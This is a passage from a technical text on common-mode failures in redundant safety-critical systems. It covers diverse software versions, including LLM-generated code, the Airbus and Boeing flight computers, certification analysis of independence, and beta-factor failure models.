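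5,406 × 419 ÷ 17,296 ≈ 131

which matches the published average. No group failed more than 419 times, even though one version failed over 10,000 times by itself. Voting removed the faults peculiar to one version and left the shared fault untouched.

### Why independently written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year before Knight and Leveson's experiment. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write from a specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. Two teams that never communicate are like two random draws from this collection. On any given input the draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs,

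P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

This is the variance identity from the bad hours example, with hard inputs in place of bad hours. The joint probability equals the simple product only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that a tenth of all programs fail on the hard inputs, and that none fail on the rest.

| Probability on a random input | If failures were independent | With hard inputs |
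|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Two particular versions both fail | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| At least two of three versions fail | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the versions failed independently, voting would make the system more than 3,000 times as reliable as a single version. With hard inputs, voting makes it less than four times as reliable. Voting can even increase the chance of failure. If 60 percent of programs fail on some input, a majority of three fails on it about 65 percent of the time.

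The model also explains van der Meulen and Revilla's finding that the ratio of joint failures to the independent prediction can rise even as the overall failure rate falls. Careful development removes the easy mistakes first, so the remaining failures are concentrated on the hardest inputs.

Keeping the teams apart does not solve this problem, because the model already assumes that they never copy each other's mistakes.

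### Different methods

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different algorithms or design techniques. An input may be hard for one method and easy for the other, so the methods have separate functions, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the joint probability in this form:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

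As with channels that fail under different conditions, the covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Ghanem also shows that the covariance is never negative if a common underlying difficulty drives both functions upwards. A vague sentence in the specification could be such a difficulty for any method.

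Continuing the example, let each method have its own hard inputs, again one in 1,000, with a tenth of programs failing on them. If the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap, the versions never fail together. If half of each set is common to both, the joint probability is

0.5 × 10⁻³ × (0.1)² = 5 × 10⁻⁶

which is half the figure for two versions by one method but still 500 times the product of 10⁻⁸. To get down to the product, the methods could share only one in 1,000 of their hard inputs. Diversity can be well worth having without coming near independence.

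A further result holds whatever the covariance. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative,

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])

The two versions in a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than the average of the rates for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. A mixed pair may still do worse than two A versions if B is a much worse method. An engineer who cannot tell which method is better should mix them, but one with good evidence for one method must choose between mixing them and using that method for both versions.

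### Different language models as different methods

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much diversity comes from changing the model, the programming language or the prompt. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. Each prompt asked for a direct solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt.

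The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41 percent of the total. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. If two programs fail independently, one on F₁ of T tests and the other on F₂, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For two programs that each fail 5 of 30 tests, this is 0.83. The actual overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above the expected number on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases.

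They then grouped the programs and took a majority vote. A group counted as correct only if the majority passed every test for a problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The table shows the groups' improvement as a share of what independent failures would have given.

| Group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
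| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and asking one model to be unconventional barely helped. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the improvement expected from independent failures with three versions and 0.69 with five. This pair also had the least correlated failures, as Littlewood and Miller's formula would predict. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone, because versions from a weaker model can outvote those from a better one.

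Nogueira and colleagues' prediction for independence treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess over that prediction comes from difficult tests and need not come from anything the models have in common. The cause matters little for reliability, because a voter fails either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. The gap between groups from one model and mixed groups is better evidence for that choice. It suggests that each model also tends to make certain errors of its own, which using another model can partly offset.

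Programs with the same mistake could also fail different tests. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. One problem was to find which values on a grid were connected, and 34 programs failed it, with 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values lay. An engineer who compared only the lists of failed tests might have taken these for many separate faults.

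The twelve models did not include the largest of their time, and the strongest of them had the most distinct failures, so the exact fractions may not hold for newer systems. Contest problems also have precise specifications with a single correct answer, which removes one source of shared error common in real projects.

### Airbus and Boeing 777 flight computers

Aircraft makers adopted diversity while the debate continued, and they applied it to different parts of their designs. Ashmore and colleagues describe the primary flight controls of the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, and of the later Boeing 777.

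| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Main computers | Two types, the ELAC and the spoiler elevator computer (SEC), from different suppliers | Three identical primary flight computers |
| Inside each computer | A control channel and a monitoring channel | Three computing lanes |
| Processors | Motorola 68010 in the ELAC, Intel 80186 in the SEC | Intel 80486, Motorola 68040 and AMD 29050, one in each lane |
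| Software | Four different programs, one for each type of computer and channel | Separate teams, all using the language Ada, with different compilers |
| Response to a fault | The faulty computer disconnects and a spare takes over | The system selects the median output and the lanes monitor each other |

On the A320, an error in the ELAC's control program should make its output differ from that of the monitor program, and the SEC that takes over runs neither program. On the 777, a faulty processor or compiler should affect one lane in each computer, leaving the other two lanes to outvote it. An error common to all three lanes would affect all three computers, since the computers are identical.

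The 777's software is less diverse than the use of separate teams suggests. On an earlier Boeing project, the 7J7, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence irreparably damaged. The answers gave every team the same interpretation, including any mistakes in it. Boeing could hardly have refused to answer, since the teams might then have built programs that disagreed when nothing was wrong. Most of the difference between the 777's lanes therefore comes from the processors and compilers.

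Diversity worked in an early A320 incident. An air conditioning failure overheated the computers, and one batch of ELACs contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range. Both ELACs shut down, and the SECs took control. This happened once in the type's first 1.5 million flight hours, a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ELACs assumed to be independent would probably have given a much lower figure. The SECs kept working because their hardware was different, so the incident is little evidence of how well different programs protect against software errors.

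Neither manufacturer quantified the benefit of diverse software. Airbus treated it as an extra precaution and developed each program to the strictest software standard of the time. It also kept a mechanical backup for the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, but claimed no credit for it in the safety calculation. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that design diversity "cannot be relied upon" against common mode failures in software. They are right if relying on diversity means multiplying failure probabilities, but diversity is still a sensible additional defence, since the experiments with voting generally found some improvement.

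### A simple channel that may be perfect

In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way to justify multiplying probabilities again, which requires two very different channels. Channel A is a complex program that does the whole job and has some probability, p_A, of failing on each demand. Channel B is much simpler, perhaps only able to shut a reactor down or keep an aircraft within basic limits. Its developers make it simple enough to verify thoroughly, possibly by mathematical proof, so that it may contain no faults at all.

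A channel without faults never fails, whatever the input. Assessors can therefore ask how likely it is that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. Call this probability p_B. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. So the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
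4. B was either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived. Once p_A is known, B's status gives no further information about whether A will fail on a random demand.
5. So P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 10⁻³, the bound is their product, 10⁻⁷ per demand. Multiplying would be invalid for two ordinary programs that fail on 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ of demands, because both might fail on the same hard inputs, whereas a perfect channel has none. The bound is cautious, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

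The product holds for known values of p_A and p_B, but in practice assessors have only uncertain estimates of them. An assessor who has overestimated the quality of one channel may have overestimated the other for the same reason, for instance because both teams relied on the same mistaken requirement. This is the problem of one uncertain failure rate for both channels in a new form. Littlewood and Rushby handle it by setting aside a probability C that some shared mistake undermines both channels completely. If the remaining doubts about the two channels are independent, the bound becomes

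C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's average estimates once that shared mistake is excluded. With C = 10⁻⁵ and the same values as before, the total is about 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from C. Cutting p_B, the probability that B is imperfect, to a tenth would then improve the result by less than 1 percent. The better investment would be to check the requirements, or to give B requirements that do not derive from A's.

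Assessors cannot measure p_B by running the channel, because a faulty channel can succeed many times before the fault appears. They have to judge it from the channel's simplicity, its proofs and the record of similar developments. A claim of 10⁻³ is less extreme than a claim of 10⁻⁹, and it is easier to defend if the program is short. But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so if the specification is wrong, B is imperfect even if the proof is sound.

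The bound also covers only B's failures to act when it should. A monitor that can take control might act when nothing is wrong, as the stall protection did on Lufthansa 1829, and A's reliability gives no protection against that. The designer has to limit how often the monitor intervenes by mistake, or make sure that a mistaken intervention is safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a reactor shutdown, which is expensive but usually safe even when it is unnecessary.

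## How certification checks the assumption of independence

Diverse programs and simple backup channels reduce the chance that one design error disables every channel, but a manufacturer must still show that nothing else links its redundant channels. The FAA divides this work into three studies. Zonal safety analysis starts from a place on the aircraft, particular risk analysis from an event such as a burst tyre, and common mode analysis from the AND gates of the fault tree.

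### Places, events and AND gates

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine the equipment installed close together in each zone of the aircraft. They check it against installation standards and look for interference between systems and mistakes that mechanics could make. They also consider choices that installers make for themselves, such as how to route and support a bundle of wires. The analysis is meant to find failures that one system can tolerate but that could damage neighbouring systems. For example, a slow hydraulic leak might do little harm to the hydraulic system but soak an electrical connector below it.

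In a particular risk analysis, engineers take one event that begins outside the systems under study and trace everything it could damage, simultaneously or in sequence. The FAA's examples include fire, leaking fluid, bird strikes, burst tyres, lightning, strong radio fields and fragments of rotating machinery. The engine break-up on United 232 was one such event. Manufacturers usually protect against these events by duplicating systems and keeping the copies apart.

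Separation is not always possible. The aviation authorities of Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada give three reasons in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* (2025). The airframe may not have enough room. The aircraft's layout may make exposure unavoidable, as when a fragment of one engine can hit another. Moving a line away from one hazard may put it in the path of another. The manufacturer then has to persuade the authority that it has taken every practical precaution. The FAA likewise says all three studies are meant to ensure that independence "can either be assured or deemed acceptable". A certified aircraft can therefore contain known exceptions to the independence that its fault trees assume.

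In a common mode analysis, engineers check whether one mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance could cause all the failures that a fault tree combines in an AND gate. They also consider shared components, and environmental conditions that the particular risk analyses have not covered. The analysis should find causes like the missing seals on Eastern 855.

### Common mode analysis step by step

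The aviation industry's standard method is in Appendix M of *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The document is a recommended practice, so manufacturers may use another method that works equally well.

Checks of independence start during the preliminary safety assessment, while engineers can still change the design fairly cheaply. Analysts take the hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions from the functional hazard assessment and look at the AND gates beneath each one. From these gates they derive independence principles, which state what must be independent for the assessment to hold. For example, a principle may state that the command lane of a computer must be independent of its monitor lane. Analysts can also work from minimal cut sets. A set {A, B, C} gives three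 pairs to check: A with B, A with C, and B with C.

*Independence Requirement Analysis for Common-Mode Analysis of Aircraft System Safety* (Ruan, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes weaknesses in both starting points. AND gates appear at many levels of a large tree, and an analyst can easily overlook some. Minimal cut sets list every combination, but only of basic events, so they may not show a dependence between larger units, such as two whole lanes.

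The analysts then prepare a questionnaire by adapting the general table of shared causes in Appendix M to their project's design. Ruan and colleagues give a short checklist of this kind, which the table below shows alongside earlier cases of each type.

| Type of shared cause | Examples on the checklist | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and design | Same electrical or hydraulic supply, ventilation, hardware, software or material | The counter in all four Boeing 787 generator control units |
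| Manufacturing | Same manufacturer or procedure | The batch of A320 computers with a component that could not tolerate heat |
| Operation | Same staff or procedure | The missing seals on Eastern 855 |
| Environment | Electromagnetic fields, radiation, temperature, grit, vibration | The ice crystals that blocked Air France 447's pitot probes |

Next, the analysts apply every question to every independence principle. For two lanes that share a power supply, for example, they work out what would happen if it failed or delivered the wrong voltage, and what in the design would prevent or limit the damage. They record the effects and mitigations in a table. If the mitigations are inadequate, the manufacturer has to change the design, improve the manufacturing, or justify the remaining dependence to the authority.

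Asking 40 questions about each of 30 principles would require 1,200 answers, many of which would need supporting documents. Klim and Balazinski (2007), in *Methodology for the Common Mode Analysis*, call the task extremely complex because so many shared causes are possible. They propose sorting the AND gates into four categories and analysing some categories in more depth than others. This reduces the work, but a gate placed in the wrong category may get too little attention.

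### Is disciplined development enough?

Appendix M gives little guidance on handling development errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. The four authorities had been treating these errors differently, and the industry complained that the differences made it slow to get an aircraft approved in several countries. Most of the difficult cases had involved fly-by-wire controls, in which computers turn the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. Experts from the authorities met between February 2022 and April 2025 to agree on a common approach. EASA's *CMTS TST (Certification Management Team Secretariat Task Specific Team)* gives 8 May 2025 as the date of approval.

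The central disagreement was whether development assurance is enough to protect against a common error. Development assurance is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The FAA recommends it for complex systems because nobody can test every state they might enter. *The Why of Development Assurance* (2025) argues that it fills the gaps in knowledge that arise when engineers choose a complex design. If it fills them well enough, a manufacturer that has followed the strictest process should not also need a second, different design.

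Discipline alone may not be enough, because tests can miss the conditions that trigger an error. The Certification Management Team says developers probably did not anticipate those conditions and so did not test for them. More reviews by people with the same expectations may not help. Development assurance did not remove the error in the 787's generator control units, and airlines were already flying the aircraft when the FAA issued its directive about the units.

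The authorities decided to require both disciplined development and an architecture that tolerates errors. The Certification Management Team distinguishes error minimisation, which makes errors less likely to remain in the certified design, from error tolerance, which limits the harm if one does remain. Manufacturers already take both approaches with hardware by choosing reliable parts and installing redundant ones.

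Industry practice recognises four types of independence, which contribute to these goals in different ways.

| Type | What it involves | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Process independence | Someone other than the developer checks the work | Error minimisation |
| Item development independence | Engineers develop separate software or hardware items differently | Error tolerance |
| Functional independence | The channels perform different functions with different requirements | Error tolerance |
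| Physical independence | Equipment is far apart or has barriers between it | Zonal and particular risks |

Only functional independence offers much protection against a wrong requirement, because separate teams can still share a mistake in their specification. Writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram does not make the functions independent. A simpler backup mode that behaves differently and uses fewer sensors comes closer to independence, but the Certification Management Team concedes that it is difficult to define how different two functions must be.

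Certification authorities prefer error tolerance at a high level of the design. Using two compilers protects against an error in one compiler but not against errors in the source code or the requirements. A monitor that checks how the whole aircraft responds can detect the effects of all three, as long as the same error doesn't also disable the monitor or the action it triggers. Such monitors are especially useful for flight control laws, the rules that convert pilots' commands into control movements, because engineers find it hard to write two different high-level specifications for them.

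### An error tree for a flap system

The Certification Management Team illustrates its method with an imaginary control system for flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wings to increase lift at low speed. The system's computer has a command lane and a monitor lane. The command lane drives the flap motor, but the motor runs only if the monitor lane enables it. The two lanes also send separate signals to release the flap brakes.

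One catastrophic failure condition is that the flaps stop working and the crew gets no warning. The analysts draw a separate fault tree for it that contains only development errors. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
Flaps stop working and the crew gets no warning
└── AND
    ├── Flaps stop working
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Error in motor control
    │       ├── Error in brake release
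    │       └── Error in the reading of the flap lever
    └── Crew gets no warning
        └── OR
            ├── Error in the cockpit alerting system
            ├── Error in the monitor lane's fault reporting
            └── Error in the monitor lane's check for unresponsive flaps
```

The authorities instruct analysts not to assign a probability to any of these errors. *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace* (Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini, 2024) reports that industry does not assign probabilities to common modes because it has no practical way to estimate them. The error tree therefore lists combinations, and its results do not enter the quantitative fault tree. If an authority accepts a remaining common error, the calculated 10⁻⁹ does not change.

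The analysts list the minimal cut sets of the error tree and ask whether one mistake could produce every error in a set.

| Errors in the minimal cut set | Could one mistake cause both? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirement for the motor command, and wrong requirement for the cockpit alerts | Unlikely, since different suppliers develop the two systems for different functions | Acceptable |
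| Command lane software fails to release the brakes, and monitor lane software fails to report the fault | Unlikely, since the programs have different functions, separate development and separate processors | Acceptable |
| Monitor lane software fails to enable the motor, and monitor lane hardware prevents fault reporting | Unrealistic, since one is a software error and the other a hardware error | No further evaluation |
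| Monitor lane processor fails to enable brake release, and monitor lane processor fails to detect unresponsive flaps | Yes, since both functions run on one processor | Unacceptable |

In the last set, a single error in the processor could both stop the flaps and suppress the warning, even though the set looks like a double failure because its two errors are on different branches of the tree. The designers would have to change the architecture or add some other protection, then repeat the evaluation.

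An acceptable result also covers only the sources of error that the analysts considered. For the two programs in the second row, the Certification Management Team notes that shared development tools, libraries or models could still introduce the same error into both. A shared mistake in the system requirements needs its own entry in the table.

Identical parts can be acceptable if the design keeps their errors from causing harm. Both lanes of the flap computer use the same type of input/output chip, so a design error in the chip could make both lanes send the same wrong flap position to the primary flight controls. The software protects the position with a check code. If the chip corrupts the value, the flight controls detect the mismatch and use a safe default. The check would not catch a wrong position calculated by the software, because the software would attach a valid code to it.

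The result of the independence check depends on how finely the analysts divide the system. If they put all of a flight control computer's work in one box, they may not see that the same error could make both its normal mode and the function that switches to a backup fail. If they break the control laws down into individual filters and limits, every piece looks simple, and they no longer see errors in how the pieces interact. The Certification Management Team expects analysts to adjust the level of detail as they go, and to supplement the fault tree with a search that starts from shared resources and works upwards.

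### Errors that the design cannot tolerate

Full error tolerance may be possible for fairly simple systems, but the authorities accept that it may not be possible for fly-by-wire controls. They therefore require tolerance "to the maximum practical extent", judged against the current state of the art. The manufacturer must identify any remaining exposure and explain why further protection is impractical. The Certification Management Team discusses four arguments that can support this explanation but do not count as error tolerance.

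One argument is that a part is too simple for a hidden design error to be a concern. Engineers can analyse and test the position sensors on the flap lever completely, for example. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this simplicity, and should not divide a complex system into small pieces to call each one simple.

Service history can provide useful evidence for a widely used component, such as the electronics for a standard data link, but authorities would not normally accept it for a whole system. The triple computer failure on the China Airlines A330, which happened after long service without a similar event, supports their caution.

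Extra testing can reveal unintended behaviour, especially when engineers test several systems together. It makes remaining errors less likely but does not limit their effects, so the authorities do not accept it as a substitute for a design that tolerates errors.

The weakest argument is usually that the pilots will cope. They would need to recognise the problem and correct it in time, which may be impossible near the ground. A manufacturer also can't test how crews respond to an error whose effects nobody knows. If engineers knew the effects well enough to write a procedure, they could probably design a better protection against them.

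The authorities agreed on the rules, the terms, the method and most of what manufacturers should document. They set no pass mark, concluding that they could not fully agree on which results are acceptable "without being overly prescriptive". The Certification Management Team calls the assessment inherently subjective and advises manufacturers to consult the authorities early. The dispute over principle is therefore largely settled, but two authorities could still disagree about whether the same analysis shows that a design is tolerant enough.

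### The objection that diversity adds complexity

A second program, a monitor or a backup mode can have its own errors, and so can the logic that switches between them. An engineer might reasonably argue that the same effort should go into making one design simple and correct.

The Certification Management Team accepts that complexity generally creates more opportunities for error, but argues that fly-by-wire systems are already so complex that the extra protection may add relatively little to that complexity. It also expects each error to do less harm, because the design as a whole is better at containing errors. Development assurance then has to keep the added complexity under control.

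The reply is persuasive for a monitor much simpler than the system it checks, but less so when the added protection can command the aircraft, as on Lufthansa 1829. The authorities offer no measurements of how many errors diversity adds or contains, so their argument rests on engineering judgment. The experiments on diverse software described earlier support some benefit from diversity, but they did not test the switching logic of a complete aircraft system.

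The authorities ask analysts to examine every added protection as a possible source of error. Analysts must also give equal attention to wrong behaviour and loss of function, because a measure against one can make the other worse. For example, a monitor that shuts down a computer at the slightest disagreement makes a wrong command less likely, but it could shut down every computer when they all encounter the same unexpected input.

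### Causes that nobody listed

A questionnaire can reveal only the kinds of shared cause it lists, but analysts do not have to predict the exact fault. The entry "same software" would have drawn attention to the 787's four generator control units even if nobody had imagined the counter overflow. In Rausand's terms, analysts can identify the coupling factor without knowing the root cause.

The Certification Management Team asks analysts to focus more on the effects of a common error than on its source. A different program or an independent monitor that can contain the effect may protect the aircraft from mistakes that nobody foresaw.

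The method is weaker when analysts overlook the coupling factor. On Eastern 855, the important link was the supply of chip detectors, so asking about shared staff would have produced a reassuring answer. Asking whether the Boeing 7J7's programming teams were separate would likewise not have revealed the link between them.

Some questions also have true but not very informative answers. For example, every pair of channels on an aircraft shares the "same environment". Analysts have to judge whether the shared conditions matter, and a table of causes and mitigations does not show how much more often two channels fail together in severe vibration or heat. Analysts can therefore answer every question and still have little idea of how much dependence remains.

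The 2025 agreement also leaves out errors in manufacturing, installation and maintenance, although a full common mode analysis must cover them. The Certification Management Team reports growing concern about manufacturing errors that quality checks and acceptance tests may miss, and recommends further work on them.

### What models can automate

Software can do much of the work of finding independence principles. In model-based safety analysis, engineers describe how each component can fail and how its failures spread to others. The software then generates the minimal cut sets and can regenerate them whenever the design changes.

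Lanzani and colleagues used this approach to compare two flight control architectures. One has two flight control computers and a selector that switches to the second if the first fails. The other adds a third computer, and the selector uses the middle one to decide between the other two. Their method extracted from each model every pair of components that appear together in a minimal cut set and therefore must be independent.

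| | Two computers | Three computers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure events | 49 | 64 |
| Pairs that must be independent | 657 | 1,607 |
| Pairs found in a two-member cut set | 628 | 601 |
| Pairs whose smallest cut set has three members | 29 | 865 |
| Pairs whose smallest cut set has four or more | 0 | 141 |

The third computer added 15 failure events and 950 pairs to check, but the number of pairs in two-member sets, where a shared cause would amount to a single failure, fell slightly. Most of the new pairs belong to larger sets, in which at least one more failure has to occur. Ranking pairs by the size of their sets helps analysts decide which pairs to check first.

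The models also revealed single failures in both architectures. In the architecture with three computers, one set of sensors feeds two of them, and wrong data from those sensors can disable both. Another program calculated the fewest signal converters the computers could share without creating new single failures, which was four for the first architecture and six for the second.

The software is less reliable at identifying whether two components are likely to fail together. It infers from their names whether they perform the same function. For the 87 percent of pairs that do not, it reports that "there is no reason to suspect a common mode". In the flap system, brake release and the check for unresponsive flaps are different functions, yet one processor error could disable both. Lanzani and colleagues treat these automatic results as early assumptions, not as proof of independence. Their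 method can also account for shared resources, but only those that an engineer has specified.

Ruan and colleagues compare more of the components' properties. Their software builds a matrix with a 1 wherever a fault can spread from one component to another. When several faults must combine to cause a failure, the program traces each back to its origin and looks for components that share a type or label, such as a power supply, module or manufacturer. For a flight computer with 13 components and interfaces, it found ten pairs to examine, eight of which led to independence requirements.

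A conventional fault tree analysis of the same computer gave the same results. The model saved work and made updates easier, but it did not reveal any dependence that the older method had missed. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture every physical interaction. The model also relies on people to choose labels from a checklist. If two different components share a maintenance procedure and nobody has labelled it, the software will not pair them on that basis.

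## Putting a number on shared causes: the beta factor and related models

A common mode analysis lists ways in which one cause could disable several channels, but it does not estimate how often that will happen. Nuclear safety studies needed such an estimate to predict how often a reactor's redundant pumps, valves and generators would all fail when called on. In the mid-1970s K. N. Fleming proposed a simple way to get one, the beta-factor model. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) lists 20 models in the family that grew from it. Other industries adopted the model largely through IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

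### Splitting a channel's failure rate

Fleming assumed that some causes of failure affect only one channel and that the rest disable all the channels together. If each channel fails at a total rate λ, the beta factor, β, is the fraction of those failures that come from causes disabling all the channels:

rate of independent failures = (1 − β)λ

rate of shared failures = βλ

Rausand points out that β is also a conditional probability. If a mechanic finds one channel failed, β is the chance that a shared cause was responsible, in which case the other channels have failed too.

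In the fault tree, the shared cause becomes an extra event under an OR gate:

```
Both channels fail
└── OR
    ├── AND
    │   ├── Channel A fails from its own causes: (1 − β)λ
    │   └── Channel B fails from its own causes: (1 − β)λ
    └── A shared cause disables both channels: βλ
```

For the two-channel example, with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a one-hour flight and β = 0.1, the result is

(2.7 × 10⁻⁵)² + 0.1 × (3 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

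This is more than 3,000 times the original product of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. With a beta factor of 0.1, the second channel makes the function only ten times safer, rather than the 33,000 times calculated by assuming independence.

| Channels | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
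| 3 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

To bring the shared part alone down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, β must be at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ (3 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 30,000. Three channels could then meet the limit, because their independent failures are negligible. With two channels, independent failures already use up nine-tenths of the limit, so β would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA's tolerance of three times the limit would relax that to 7 × 10⁻⁵.

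Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, estimates that common cause failures are typically a tenth of all failures. Jones concludes that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little if each unit is fairly reliable. If β is 0.1 and each unit fails on one mission in ten, the chance of losing every unit is 1.8 percent with two units and 1.1 percent with three, so the third is useful. If each unit fails on only one mission in 100, the chance is 0.108 percent with two and 0.100 percent with three, so the third adds little. Shared causes dominate with fewer units when each unit is more reliable, and aircraft channels are very reliable.

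The extra event is meant for causes not already in the tree. If an analyst knows that one power supply feeds both channels, that supply's failure should be a separate event in the tree, like the engine break-up on United 232. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), a guide for the American nuclear industry, restricts the term "common cause failure" to the dependent failures that remain after this step. If the records used to estimate β include failures from lost power, and the tree also has a separate event for lost power, the analyst will count that cause twice and the total will be too high.

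### Causes that disable only some channels

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every channel, but real shared failures are often partial. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 405 common cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2020. Only 69 were complete, meaning roughly that the whole group of components failed together.

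The difference matters most when a system needs more than one working channel. Suppose engineers recorded 100 failure events in groups of three identical channels. One channel failed in 95 events, two failed in 4 events, and all three failed in 1 event. That makes 95 + 8 + 3 = 106 channel failures, of which 11 were shared.

The multiple Greek letter model describes these records by adding a second parameter, γ (gamma). Here β is the probability that a failed channel's cause also disabled at least one other channel, which is 11/106, or about 0.10. Given that it did, γ is the probability that it disabled the third as well, which is 3/11, or about 0.27. A group of four channels needs a third parameter, δ (delta).

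The alpha-factor model uses the same records but counts events instead of channel failures. The factor αₖ is the fraction of events in which exactly k channels failed, so α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.04 and α₃ = 0.01. Engineers can read these values directly from an event database, which helps explain the model's popularity. According to Ma and colleagues, nuclear risk studies now mostly use one of these two models.

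If each channel fails at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the hourly probabilities from shared causes are as follows.

| Calculation | All three channels fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple Greek letter or alpha-factor model | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Beta-factor model, counting all 11 shared failures | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Beta-factor model, counting only the triple failure | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

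An analyst who counts every shared failure in β overestimates the loss of all three channels almost fourfold. An analyst who counts only triple failures gets that figure right but underestimates the loss of two channels by a factor of five. The first column applies to three engines when any one of them can keep the aircraft flying, and the second applies to three sensors with a majority vote.

The binomial failure rate model describes how partial failures come about. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* attributes it to W. E. Vesely. Each channel has its own constant failure rate, and shocks such as a flood or a voltage surge strike the group at another constant rate. In each shock, every channel fails with probability p, independently of the others. If p is 0.5 and there are three channels, one shock in eight disables all of them, three in eight disable two, three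 in eight disable one, and one in eight disables none. A fourth channel would halve the probability of a shock disabling them all. If p is 1, the shock is lethal and extra channels don't help, as in the beta-factor model.

Bad hours work much like these shocks. In the earlier example, a beta factor of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ would reproduce the joint probability of 1.04 × 10⁻⁸ for two channels. For three channels, the same beta factor would give almost 10⁻⁸, whereas the correct probability is about 10⁻¹¹. The beta-factor model can be far too pessimistic about a third channel when the danger is a harsh environment rather than a single destructive event. Govardhan Rao and colleagues likewise report that the original model suits pairs of channels but predicts lower reliability than engineers have observed in systems with more channels.

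The choice of model matters less than the data. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) cites two comparison exercises from 1987, one European and one Scandinavian, in which the choice made little difference as long as the analysts used consistent data. The agency also warns that ignoring partial failures underestimates the risk, by an amount that depends on how many channels the system needs.

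### Estimates from event records

The most direct way to estimate these parameters is to count failures. The Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which updates its estimates every five years. For motor-driven pumps failing to start, Ma and colleagues give α₂ as 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 involves two pumps. That corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.02 for a pair of pumps, because each shared event counts as two pump failures.

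The records are thin even for the whole American nuclear industry, and they are getting thinner.

| Period | Common cause events | Events per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
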